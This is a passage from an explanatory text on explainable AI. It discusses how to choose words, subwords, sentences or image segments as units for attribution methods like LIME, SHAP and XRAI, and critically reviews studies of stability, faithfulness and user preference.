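Fragments cause a different problem when the word to be explained is one the model wrote. Conti and colleagues studied why speech translation models choose a feminine form over a masculine one. In Italian, a male student is "studente" and a female student is "studentessa", which the tokenizer splits into "studente" and "ssa". The usual way to get a word's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its fragments. In one sentence, this made "studente" more likely (0.908) than "studentessa" (0.899), although the model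 had written "studentessa". The figure for "studente" is too high because it includes the cases where the model goes on to add "ssa". When Conti and colleagues also accounted for the probability that the word ended there, "studente" fell to 0.004.

The two calculations ranked the forms differently in fewer than ten examples. Over the whole dataset, the correction made no significant difference to how well the explanations identified the sounds behind the choice of gender. The correction matters mainly to someone reading a single explanation.

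### Repeated words, stems and suffixes

Once subword fragments are merged into words, repeated occurrences of a word can still be treated as one unit or as separate units. LIME treats a text as a bag of words, a list of distinct words without their order or position, so it removes all occurrences of a word together. In "The cast is good but the script is not good", the score for "good" therefore combines praise for the cast with criticism of the script. If each occurrence were its own unit, the first "good" could get a positive score and the second a negative one.

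Scoring each occurrence of a word separately is less helpful when a writer repeats a point. If a review contains "terrible" five times, deleting one may change nothing, because four are enough for a confident prediction. If the model treats all five alike, the Shapley value of each is a fifth of their combined effect, and the word may drop out of a list of the strongest influences. A bag of words combines the five into one feature, which gets the whole effect. Zafar and colleagues complain that explanations by tokens often highlight many duplicates and synonyms, which makes the message hard to see.

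Stemming groups different forms of a word, such as "enjoy", "enjoyed" and "enjoying", into one unit. This shortens the list of units, and most readers would not miss the distinction. But a stemmer that cuts off too much could put "hopeful" and "hopeless" together under "hope", and their opposite effects would partly cancel.

Stemming is riskier in languages that express more through suffixes. Turkish words can have several suffixes on one stem, as in Altinok's example "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), which consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from). "Gelmeyecekti" means roughly "was not going to come" and consists of "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). Stemming it would leave only "come" and lose the negation.

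A single Turkish word can thus be as coarse a unit as an English phrase. If a classifier's answer depends on the "me" in "gelmeyecekti", a word-level explanation cannot show that. Subword tokens could show it if the tokenizer split the word in the right places, but Altinok says that standard tokenizers often break up stems and blur the boundaries between suffixes. Developers also have little reason to switch tokenizers for the sake of explanations, because in an earlier Turkish comparison that Altinok summarises, standard subword tokenizers did best on most tasks and one based on grammatical parts came slightly behind.

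An explainer doesn't have to use the model's own tokens. It could divide Turkish words into their grammatical parts, remove some of them, and let the tokenizer process the resulting text. Altinok has published a list of correctly divided Turkish words for testing tokenizers, which shows what such units would look like. Cutting the negative suffix "me" out of "gelmeyecekti" leaves "gelyecekti", which is not a word; the correct positive form is "gelecekti". The mapping from units back to text would therefore have to include some rules of Turkish grammar.

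### When "good" counts in favour of a bad review

English has a version of this problem because it usually puts negation in a separate word. In a classifier like the one invented earlier for "It was not good", but with slightly different scores, only "not" and "good" affect the estimated probability that a review is positive.

| Words present | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
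| "good" alone | 0.9 |
| "not" alone | 0.4 |
| both | 0.2 |

The same calculation as before gives "good" a Shapley value of +0.1 (the average of +0.4 and −0.2) and "not" a value of −0.4 (the average of −0.1 and −0.7). If the two words form one unit, its value is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

The +0.1 looks strange because nobody who reads "not good" takes "good" as praise. The Shapley formula produces it by splitting the effect of combining the two words equally between them. If the words acted independently, their effects of +0.4 and −0.1 would bring the score to 0.8. The actual score is 0.2, so the combination accounts for −0.6, and each word receives −0.3. "Good" gets 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 and "not" gets −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4. The calculation is correct, but a reader who sees only the two final numbers cannot tell that the words interacted.

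Scoring the phrase as a whole gives a result that matches how people read it. However, −0.3 doesn't show which word was responsible, so a reader could not tell "not good" from a phrase in which one word was harmless. This seems a minor drawback for negation, because people understand "not good" as one judgement.

Explaining text by phrases requires deciding which words belong together. The simplest method uses n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words. For example, "It was not good" contains the two-word sequences "It was", "was not" and "not good". These overlap, so removing "was not" also removes part of "not good", and an explainer can't remove each unit independently. Zafar and colleagues avoid this by requiring groups that do not overlap. Words that belong together also aren't always adjacent. In "not a very good film", two words separate the negation from the adjective, so it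 is useful that Sokol and Flach allow units made of separated words.

Amara and colleagues describe two more elaborate approaches. HEDGE builds a hierarchy of word clusters according to how strongly the words interact in the model. SyntaxShap, their own method, combines words along the grammatical links in the sentence. Grammar seems more likely to produce groups that a reader recognises. Clusters based on the model's behaviour may be more faithful, but if a model has learned an odd association, they may group words that no person would.

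### Adding up scores or removing whole groups

There are two ways to score a group of words, which Zafar and colleagues call indirect and direct. The indirect method scores each token separately and adds up the scores. The direct method treats the group as a unit, so every altered copy of the text contains either the whole group or none of it.

In the "not good" example, adding up the Shapley values of the words and treating the phrase as a unit both give −0.3, but the two methods do not always agree. Suppose the text is "Not good. Joking!" and the classifier behaves as before, except that "Joking!" raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8 when "not" and "good" are both present and has no effect otherwise. Adding up the Shapley values of the words gives +0.1 for the first sentence and +0.2 for the second. Treating each sentence as a unit gives 0 for the first and +0.3 for the second.

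The totals are the same, since both pairs add up to the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. But the methods divide the effect of the joke, which needs all three words, differently. With words as units, the formula splits it equally among the three words, so the first sentence gets two thirds. With sentences as units, each sentence gets half. The two methods always agree if words act alone or interact only in pairs. They can disagree when two or more words in a group interact jointly with something outside it, as regularly happens with irony, conditions and contrasts in real documents.

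The direct method measures what difference a sentence makes as a whole, which is probably what a reader wants to know. It is also much easier to compute. A film review with 232 words in ten sentences has 2²³² possible masks over its words but only 1,024 over its sentences. Zafar and colleagues used slightly more than 2,048 model queries for each explanation, which is enough to try every sentence mask for this review but only a tiny fraction of the word masks.

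Some methods can score a sentence only indirectly, by adding up the scores of its tokens. Integrated Gradients, for example, gradually changes the input from a blank text to the real one and attributes the resulting change in the model's output to individual tokens. It never removes any text, so it can't score a sentence directly.

### Are sentence scores more stable?

Zafar and colleagues tested whether explanations by sentence are more reliable than explanations by token. They trained four language models (BERT, a variant called RoBERTa, and a smaller version of each) on each of three datasets: IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles that were either neutral or promotional. For each of the 12 pairs of model and dataset, they compared which tokens or sentences ranked in the top quarter, using up to 1,000 test texts.

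One test compared two models trained in the same way from different random starting values. The models gave the same answer at least 96% of the time on the film reviews and the Wikipedia articles, so their explanations should ideally be similar. Zafar and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of units in the top quarter of both explanations by the number in the top quarter of either. With direct SHAP scores, sentence explanations agreed more than token explanations in 8 of the 12 cases. Token explanations agreed more in the four Wikipedia cases, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

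The other test compared explanations of each trained model with explanations of a copy whose classification layers had random values. A good explanation should depend on what the model has learned, so here less agreement is better. Sentences did better in 10 of the 12 cases.

This second result is less impressive than it looks, because short lists are less likely than long ones to overlap by chance. An average review has ten sentences, so the top quarter is two or three of them. If two rankings of ten sentences were unrelated, their top twos would have no sentence in common 62% of the time, and their top threes 29% of the time. For BERT on the film reviews, Zafar and colleagues found no common sentence in 49% of cases, which is roughly the rate expected by chance, as it should be for an explanation of an untrained model. The corresponding figure for tokens was 8%, but long lists would nearly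 always have something in common even if they were unrelated, so the comparison between sentences and tokens partly measures the number of units.

The twin BERT models had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of the reviews. Chance cannot explain this, because unrelated rankings would agree that well at most once in 45 times. However, the result should not be generalised to all texts, because explaining by sentence lost its advantage in this test on the Wikipedia articles. These articles average 117 sentences, so an explanation by sentence is itself a long list.

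Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same text with the same model to measure how much the random choice of masks affected the result. With the direct method, sentence explanations were more stable than token explanations in every case, by 62 to 67 points on the film reviews and 12 to 36 on the Wikipedia articles. With the indirect method, they were less stable in 8 of the 12 cases. So the stability comes from removing whole sentences, which leaves far fewer masks to sample. Running SHAP on tokens and adding up the scores afterwards shortens the explanation but leaves most of the noise.

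With Integrated Gradients, sentences again did better than tokens in most of the comparisons between twin models, but tokens did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons with an untrained model. Whether sentences are more robust therefore depends on the method as well as the text.

Sentences are also less precise than tokens, which makes them a poor choice for finding the few words that drove a prediction. In a further test, Zafar and colleagues removed the top-ranked units one after another until the model changed its answer. With SHAP scores for tokens, they had to remove between 15% and 39% of the text on average, depending on the model and dataset. With direct sentence scores, they had to remove between 50% and 65%, because removing a sentence also removes many irrelevant words. Direct sentence scores did better than indirect ones in all 12 cases, but both required removing much more text than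 token scores did.

### Do readers do better with words or sentences?

None of these tests involved readers, so Zafar and colleagues also ran a study on the crowdwork site Toloka. Participants labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, one saw the most important words highlighted, and one saw the most important sentences highlighted.

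Both kinds of highlighting covered at most 10% of the text, which is about 23 words, or one sentence, in an average film review. If a sentence exceeded the limit, the researchers highlighted only part of it. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label and their average total time.

| Highlighting | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time |
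|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 2,111 s | 0.62 | 2,292 s |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 s | 0.61 | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 s | 0.65 | 2,047 s |

In both tasks, people who saw sentences were more accurate than people who saw words. With the Wikipedia articles they were also much faster, although the times varied widely within each group. Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly better for human readers.

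Their statistics do not support the word "significantly". They compared three groups in pairs, so they lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.017. The difference in accuracy between words and sentences had a p-value of 0.03 for the film reviews and 0.10 for the Wikipedia articles, both above the threshold. For the Wikipedia articles, the test across all three groups also found no significant difference (p = 0.19).

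The evidence is probably weaker still, because the test treats all the labels as independent. Each participant had to label 50 texts, so the 1,400 labels in the film-review comparison came from 28 people, and the 1,350 in the Wikipedia comparison from 27. With about 14 people in a group, one careless participant could produce 50 poor labels and noticeably move the group's average.

On the film reviews, people were less accurate with either kind of highlighting than with none. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the reviews were easy enough to judge without help. Highlighting scattered words may also draw attention away from the context that readers need, which would explain why highlighting sentences reduced accuracy less.

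Zafar and colleagues asked people for the correct label, not the label the model had chosen, because their models were nearly always right on these texts and because people often use a model's output to help them make their own decisions. The results are therefore about how explanations help people choose a label. But a developer checking whether a classifier relies on something absurd needs the precision of words. The message header "Posting", for example, would have been easy to miss inside a highlighted sentence.

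Words are a sensible default for a text of one or two sentences, with negations and fixed expressions kept together as phrases. For a long document, an explanation could rank whole sentences first and then score the words inside the most important ones. Subword tokens help few readers, mainly those who suspect that the tokenizer is causing an error.

### Can an explainer simply delete words?

Sokol and Flach consider text a convenient case for the removal rule, because an explainer can simply delete a word. Amara and colleagues object that the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting "not" from "It was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "was" leaves "It not good". If the model's output then changes, it is unclear whether the cause was the loss of information carried by "was" or the broken grammar. LIME and KernelSHAP make this problem worse,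 because both query the model on texts with most of the words missing.

The word can also be replaced with a placeholder, which keeps the remaining words in position and marks that something is missing. Zafar and colleagues used the tokenizer's symbol for unknown words. Whether a placeholder is a more natural input than a gap depends on the model. BERT was trained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol, so that symbol is a normal input for it, but the training data of models trained only to continue a text usually contains no such symbol.

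Delaunay also tested this on Tev1-0.8B, which is built on a model of the second kind, by comparing deleting words with replacing them with "[MASK]". With the placeholder, removing the top-ranked words had less effect for all four methods on all four tasks. For KernelSHAP on the three-way sentence task, comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584. Delaunay takes this as confirmation that the unfamiliar symbol makes explanations worse.

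The larger drop after deletion would not prove that by itself, because deletion could also disrupt the text more. Random removal gives more convincing evidence. Replacing random words with the placeholder lowered the probability by 0.297 on the same task, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.195, and the other three tasks showed the same pattern. Most randomly chosen words should matter little, so the placeholder itself seems to have disturbed the model, which makes deletion the better choice for this model.

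That does not make deletion harmless. On the three-way version of the emergency notes, Delaunay kept only the words that KernelSHAP had ranked highest and deleted the rest. This raised the model's average confidence in its original answer by 0.065 compared with the full note. Replacing the other words with the placeholder instead lowered it by 0.019. Delaunay's explanation is that neutral sentences in the full note dilute the model's certainty. But a few alarming words without any grammar may also produce an extreme answer because the model has no experience with such text. These numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

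Amara and colleagues recommend checking that altered texts still resemble the training data, or retraining the model on altered texts so that they are familiar. Checking is worthwhile but may rule out most of the masks that LIME and KernelSHAP need. The drawback of retraining, as with the fake-face detector, is that it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Larger units reduce the problem without any retraining. If an explainer deletes whole sentences, the remaining ones are still grammatical, and the model has probably seen many short texts like them. Some will lose their context, for example if "It ruined the film" remains but the sentence that said what "it" was is deleted. A person would have the same difficulty with the shortened text, so the model's response is at least easier to interpret than its response to "It not good".

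## How can an image be divided into parts that people recognise?

A photograph is stored as a grid of colour values, with nothing like the spaces between written words to mark where a dog ends and the snow behind it begins. Sudden changes of colour are an unreliable guide, because a husky's dark markings make sharp edges in the middle of its face, while its white chest may fade into the snow with hardly any edge. Before a prediction can be explained by regions, a program must therefore divide the image into them. Older programs compare the colours and positions of pixels, and newer ones have learned from examples what objects look like.

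### Superpixels from colour and position

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and groups pixels whose numbers are similar. The user chooses roughly how many superpixels to make. If an image has N pixels and the user wants k superpixels, each will be about S pixels wide, where

$$S = \sqrt{N/k}.$$

For a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels and 100 superpixels, S is 30.

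Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe the steps. SLIC places k centres on a regular grid, S pixels apart. It moves each centre to the spot within a block of three by three pixels where the colour changes least, so that centres are less likely to start on an edge. It then assigns every pixel to the closest centre nearby, using the distance

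$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m determines how much position counts. SLIC next moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the assignment until the centres hardly move. Finally, it attaches any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel. A large m produces compact, evenly shaped patches, and a small m produces ragged ones that follow the colours more closely.

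Quick shift, which LIME uses by default, forms superpixels by linking pixels to each other instead of assigning them to centres. It first estimates a density for each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. It then links each pixel to the closest one with a higher density, measuring closeness by colour and position. Following the links from any pixel leads to a local peak in density. Quick shift cuts links longer than a set limit, and the pixels that are still connected form a superpixel. The user cannot choose the number of superpixels directly, but can influence it by changing the limit or the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate density.

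### Where superpixels go wrong on a dog in snow

In an invented example, SLIC divides a photograph of a husky in snow, with S = 30 and m = 10. A pixel of white chest fur lies 20 pixels from the centre of a fur superpixel and 10 pixels from the centre of a snow superpixel. Its colour differs from the fur centre by 1 and from the snow centre by 3. The formula gives a distance of 6.7 to the fur and 4.5 to the snow, so SLIC assigns this pixel of the dog to the snow superpixel.

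The dog's ear is dark outside and pale inside. A pixel in the pale part is 5 pixels from the centre of the dark ear superpixel and differs from it in colour by 40. The same pixel is 25 pixels from the centre of the pale fur on the head and differs from it in colour by 2. When SLIC combines colour and position, the pixel's distance is 40.0 to the ear and 8.6 to the head, so SLIC splits the ear and groups its pale inside with the head.

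No value of m fixes both mistakes, because the chest pixel joins the fur only if m is below about 4.9 and the ear pixel joins the ear only if m is above about 49. Quick shift can make similar mistakes, because a large smooth area of snow has a high density and the links from white fur may lead into it.

*Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025), a paper on finding the object that a phrase refers to, reports that SLIC often merges foreground with background, splits large objects and mixes crowded ones together. SLIC also makes about the same number of superpixels for a simple scene as for a complicated one.

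### How finely to divide the image

An explanation cannot distinguish between things in the same segment. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a picture of a cat and a dog in which adding the cat raises the output for "cat" from about 0 to 1, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. If one segment contained both animals, it would get +0.6, and a reader would not learn that the dog lowered the output. Likewise, if a classifier recognised huskies by their collars, a segment for the whole dog would get a high score without revealing that the classifier relied on the collar.

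Smaller segments can reveal such details, but they also have disadvantages. LIME gives each piece of an important object a lower weight when the object is split into more pieces, as in the earlier example of a shape split among superpixels. An explanation that displays the top three segments covers 15% of an image divided into 20 equal parts, but only 1.5% of one divided into 200. With 200 parts, it might highlight a nostril and two patches of fur, which would do little to explain why the model predicted "husky".

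More segments also mean more possible masks, so a fixed number of model queries covers a smaller fraction of them. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) warn that LIME can produce contradictory explanations of the same image when there are many segments. Sokol and Flach point out that a small segment may also hardly change when LIME paints over it with its average colour, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

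How finely an image should be divided depends on the question. A few large segments are enough to find out whether a classifier relied on the animal or the background, but testing whether it relied on the animal's collar requires a separate segment for the collar.

### An early test on blood cells

Schallner and colleagues tested how much the segmentation algorithm changes LIME's explanations. They trained a neural network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, using a collection of 26,758 images. The network classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of malaria, and marked that sign by hand. The network recognised 85 of these cells as infected.

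For each of the 85 images, they compared the superpixel that LIME ranked highest with the marked area, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Besides SLIC and quick shift, they tested Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which joins neighbouring pixels when the difference between them is small, and compact watershed, which treats changes in brightness as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points.

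| Segmentation | Average Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick shift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that other algorithms suit LIME better than quick shift, but their results are stronger evidence that LIME's default settings were a poor choice for these cells. Tuning quick shift raised its score by 0.37, while switching from tuned quick shift to the best algorithm added only another 0.09. They tuned every method except default quick shift to maximise this score, apparently on the same images they used to measure it, so the scores may be lower on new images.

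The best scores are also suspiciously high. Two people outlining the same small parasite would probably not agree on 98% of the area. Schallner and colleagues do not explain how they treated the background outside both regions. If the calculation included it, almost any small segment would score well.

Even a correct score would measure agreement with a person, not faithfulness to the network. Schallner and colleagues do not expect compact watershed to work best in every case. It makes small, even patches, which suit parasites, and they suggest that Felzenszwalb's algorithm might do better with large, irregular features. They planned a second test on stressed tobacco plants but abandoned it because their classifier was right only half the time.

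Researchers are still studying how best to segment images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways of dividing document images for LIME. Colour and position are unlikely to help much there, since an address and a table on the same page are both black marks on white paper.

### Building regions from importance scores

XRAI, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, runs Felzenszwalb's algorithm at six levels of detail and keeps all the resulting segments, so every part of the image belongs to several overlapping segments of different sizes. It also widens each segment by five pixels, because the pixels on both sides of an edge often matter together.

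XRAI then scores the individual pixels with Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes a blank starting image into the real one. A pixel that has the same colour in both images gets no score, so with only a black starting image, the middle of a black beetle would get none. XRAI therefore uses both a black and a white starting image. Next, it repeatedly selects the segment with the highest average score over the pixels not yet covered, until it has covered the whole image. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the first 3% of the area selected contains one bird and the first 10% contains both.

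The sum of several pixels' scores can be more reliable than the individual scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues invented a model that takes two-pixel images and gives a high output only if both pixels have a particular value. Both pixels matter equally, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero. The two scores always added up to the right total, so the pair's score was correct even when the individual scores were not.

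To compare XRAI with other methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues started from a blurred image, restored the areas in the order each method ranked them, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence in its original answer returned. With the ResNet-50 classifier, XRAI scored 0.749 (higher is better) and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.515 and 0.623, depending on its starting image. Grad-CAM, an older method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal activity, scored 0.760. With the Inception classifier, XRAI scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, 0.720 against 0.703.

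XRAI had a clearer lead over Grad-CAM when Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with outlines of the objects in the images, scoring 0.836 against 0.742. Its regions therefore fit objects much better than Grad-CAM's, but the two methods are about equally good at identifying what the classifier needs. Kapishnikov and colleagues also note that nothing in XRAI's algorithm ensures that its regions are parts people would recognise. They often look like objects because high attribution scores tend to fall on objects.

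Unlike LIME, XRAI needs access to the model's internals. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes further limits of using XRAI to explain predictions of whether people would think something on a phone screen was tappable. Summarising by region may omit fine details, and raw scores can't be compared between screens. Viewers also needed practice, because a highlighted region could be text that made a nearby button look tappable, not the button itself.

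### Segmenters that have learned what objects look like

A program can also learn to segment from images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, and sometimes their parts. This method, called semantic segmentation, gives each region a name. A program trained on many labelled images of dogs and snow can separate white fur from white snow. However, it can segment only the categories in its training data. If these include "dog" but not "ear", it cannot produce a segment for the ear.

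The Segment Anything Model (SAM) from Meta outlines many kinds of objects and parts without naming them. A user can point to something in an image, or run SAM on a grid of points and collect all the outlines. These overlap, since SAM may outline a car and also its doors and windscreen.

Knab and colleagues use these overlaps to let people choose the granularity. They try a grid of 32 by 32 points and discard segments smaller than 500 pixels. If most of one segment lies inside another, they treat the smaller one as part of the larger. LIME first scores only the largest segments, such as the whole car. If the user wants more detail, the program divides the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again. This avoids cutting the entire background into small pieces. The main experiments used only the first level.

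SAM does not outline everything, so Knab and colleagues add any leftover area to the nearest segment. If SAM missed a strip of snow beside the dog, it would become part of the dog's segment. Superpixels have the same flaw, but a reader is less likely to expect it from a program that recognises objects.

Newer versions let users ask for parts by name. *SAM 3* (2025) accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in the image. Someone explaining the husky prediction could request "collar" and "ear", and the resulting parts would already have names. But *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 outlined parts of the eye less accurately than SAM 2 when users pointed to them, and that asking by name gave no advantage either. The paper also mentions that SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases,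 which would be a problem for a doctor looking for a pattern that takes a sentence to describe.

Other researchers build the segments into the classifier itself. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), SAM outlines regions, and a trained network scores each region for a list of named concepts, then combines the scores into an answer. Each region's contribution comes directly from this calculation, so no surrogate model is needed. Like the retrained detector of fake faces, though, this method explains a new classifier rather than one already in use. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) instead uses SAM to find concepts that recur across many images.

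### Are explanations by object more faithful?

Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four older algorithms inside LIME. SAM averaged 21 segments per image, and they adjusted the older algorithms to produce about as many, so that the number of segments would not determine the result. The table shows the results with standard LIME for 100 photographs and the EfficientNetB4 classifier. Each explanation consisted of up to three top-ranked segments.

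| | SAM | SLIC | Quick shift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images where the explanation alone preserved the answer | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Images where hiding the explanation changed the answer | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Average rating by people (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

SAM had no clear advantage when only the explanation was visible, but it had a large one when the explanation was hidden. This is probably because SAM often outlines a whole dog as one segment, so hiding the top segments removes the entire animal. An older algorithm may leave enough of the dog visible for the classifier to recognise it. SAM's explanations were also somewhat larger, at 0.17 on Knab and colleagues' size measure, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others.

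SAM's advantage over SLIC depends heavily on the classifier. When the explanation was hidden, SAM led SLIC by 33 images for EfficientNetB4, but by 16 for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt. In another test, which hid segments one after another, SAM did worse than SLIC with standard LIME but better with three modified versions of LIME.

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) combined SAM with Shapley values. Calculating these values directly from the classifier took too long, so the researchers trained a small surrogate model for each image. The surrogate predicts the classifier's internal features from the list of visible segments and passes them through the classifier's final layer. To test an explanation, the researchers revealed the segments in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. Their method scored 83.4 on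 photographs from both ImageNet and COCO, while LIME with superpixels scored 76.6 and 79.0 respectively.

This comparison changes the surrogate as well as the segments. When Sun and colleagues kept SAM's segments but used a linear surrogate instead of their own, the score fell by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 12.2 on COCO. Those drops come from a separate experiment, but they are large enough that much of the lead over LIME may come from the surrogate.

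Knab and colleagues provide further evidence for this in a test of 50 images with a ResNet classifier. Showing only the explanation preserved the classifier's answer for 21 images with SLIC in LIME, 20 with SAM in LIME, and 35 with the method of Sun and colleagues. Hiding the explanation changed the answer for 18, 27 and 38 images respectively. Replacing SLIC segments with SAM segments helped only in the second test, while changing how the segments are scored helped in both. However, the surrogate used by Sun and colleagues needs access to the classifier's final layer, which LIME does not.

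### Do people prefer explanations by object?

In both studies, people preferred explanations made with SAM's segments. Knab and colleagues showed explanations of 20 photographs to 87 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and those made with SAM received 60% of the top ratings. In the study by Sun and colleagues, three graduate students each chose the most understandable of eight explanations for each of 200 photographs. At least two students agreed on 184 photographs, and for 137 of these they chose the explanation made with SAM.

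These results show that people find the outline of a whole object easier to understand than scattered patches. However, neither study tested whether participants learned anything about the model, and the user studies of ConEx and FaCT did not either. In a later survey, Knab and colleagues criticise the lack of a standard procedure for such studies, in which some participants interact with explanations and others only choose the best one.

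SAM may also lose its advantage on specialised images. Sun and colleagues found signs that it works less well on some kinds of images, and Knab and colleagues warn that the older algorithms may do better when identifying the important parts takes expert knowledge. For example, an outline of a whole blood cell would be easy to name but would not show whether the network had found a parasite inside it.

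### Texture, context, boundaries and colour

A segment with a familiar name can make an explanation seem more specific than it is. If the segment "dog" gets a high score for the prediction "husky", a reader may assume that the classifier used the dog's shape, although it may have used only the texture of the fur. Hiding the segment removes both, so the score cannot distinguish between them. Cutting the dog into small tiles and shuffling them would destroy the shape but keep most of the texture. If the classifier still predicted "husky", the shape would probably not be necessary for that prediction.

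Context can also make a prediction depend on a combination of segments. For example, a classifier might recognise a husky only when a dog appears together with snow. Separate scores for "dog" and "snow" would not show this, just as separate scores for "not" and "good" did not show the negation. A surrogate that includes combinations could show it, provided that the segmentation keeps the dog and the snow apart.

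If the outline of the ears against the snow matters to the classifier, a segmentation that follows the outline exactly splits that evidence between two segments. XRAI reduces this problem by widening its segments. LIME has a further problem, because painting over an accurately outlined dog leaves a dog-shaped patch, whose shape the classifier may still recognise.

A unit can be a property of the whole image rather than a region. One example is the sepia tint that made a classifier label pictures "retro". The list of units could include one for the tint, and switching it off would restore neutral colours while leaving every object in place.

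The same idea works for the colour of a single object. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a tomato a 0.9 probability of being ripe, which falls to 0.2 if the tomato is made grey and to 0.1 if it is hidden. An explanation that uses only segments attributes 0.8 of the 0.9 to the tomato, but doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Adding a separate unit for colour shows that 0.7 comes from the colour and only 0.1 from everything else about the tomato.

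Standard explainers would divide the effect differently, because they assume that each unit can be present without the others. A hidden tomato has no visible colour, so switching its colour on changes nothing. The Shapley formula averages that case with the one where the tomato is visible, which gives only 0.35 for colour and 0.45 for the tomato. To get 0.7 for colour and 0.1 for the tomato, the explainer has to add the tomato before its colour.

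Segments cover the whole image, so they can reveal that a classifier relied on a corner nobody had thought about. But a property such as tint appears in the explanation only if someone suspected in advance that it mattered and included a unit for it.

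## What does it mean to remove a part of an image?

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so an explainer can hide a segment only by painting something in its place. The segment's score therefore measures its effect relative to that replacement. If a black patch replaces a dog's head, for example, the head's score also includes any effect the patch itself has on the prediction.

An invented classifier shows how much the replacement can matter. Its score for "wolf" is the share of the picture that is white. In one photograph, a dark dog covers 40% of the picture and snow covers the rest, so the score is 0.6. The table gives the score after an explainer hides half of the snow or the whole dog.

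| Replacement | Half the snow hidden | Whole dog hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of each segment | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Black | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| White | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Random patches, none of them white | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Another object (grass for the snow, a dark cat for the dog) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Inpainting (filling the gap to match its surroundings) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Replacing parts of the image with black, random patches or other objects shows that this classifier depends on the snow and ignores the dog. When each part is replaced with its mean colour, neither seems to matter, because white snow has a white average. With white paint or inpainting, the snow seems irrelevant and the dog seems to count against "wolf". All these scores are correct, since covering the dog with snow really does raise the score to 1.0. But they measure the effects of different replacements, and a reader who sees only the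 scores cannot tell which replacement was used.

Black works well here only because snow is white. If a classifier looked for night skies, black would fail and white would work.

### Sokol and Flach's experiment with 11 colourings

Sokol and Flach give an example with a real classifier, Inception v3, which labelled a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. The photograph is like the one in LIMEtree and is again divided into 11 segments. When they hid all but one segment, the probability was still 78% if they filled each hidden segment with its mean colour, 56% if they gave each its own random colour, and 15% if they painted them black. The mean colours produce a blurred mosaic in which the dog is still visible. Random colours destroy the original colours but keep the outlines, because neighbouring segments differ in colour. Black removes both the colours and the outlines,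 except around the remaining segment.

To test this more widely, Sokol and Flach took square photographs from the ImageNet validation set and resized them to 256 by 256 pixels. They used SLIC to divide each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 segments, leaving out images that SLIC could not divide into the required number. They compared 11 ways of colouring the hidden segments:

- six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink);
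- the mean colour of each segment;
- one random colour for all hidden segments, either kept for the whole image or drawn again for each mask;
- a separate random colour for each segment, again either kept or redrawn.

For each colouring, Sokol and Flach increased the number of hidden segments from none to all and drew 100 random masks at each step. Inception v3 then scored every altered image. They calculated the squared change in the probability of the class that had ranked first for the original photograph. For the husky, this error would be 0.004 with mean colours, 0.08 with random patches and 0.48 with black.

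Mean colours changed the predictions much less than the other ten colourings, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. The other ten gave nearly the same results as one another. Separate random colours produced slightly smaller errors than single colours, as one would expect if outlines help the classifier, but the difference was negligible. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should not use the mean colour.

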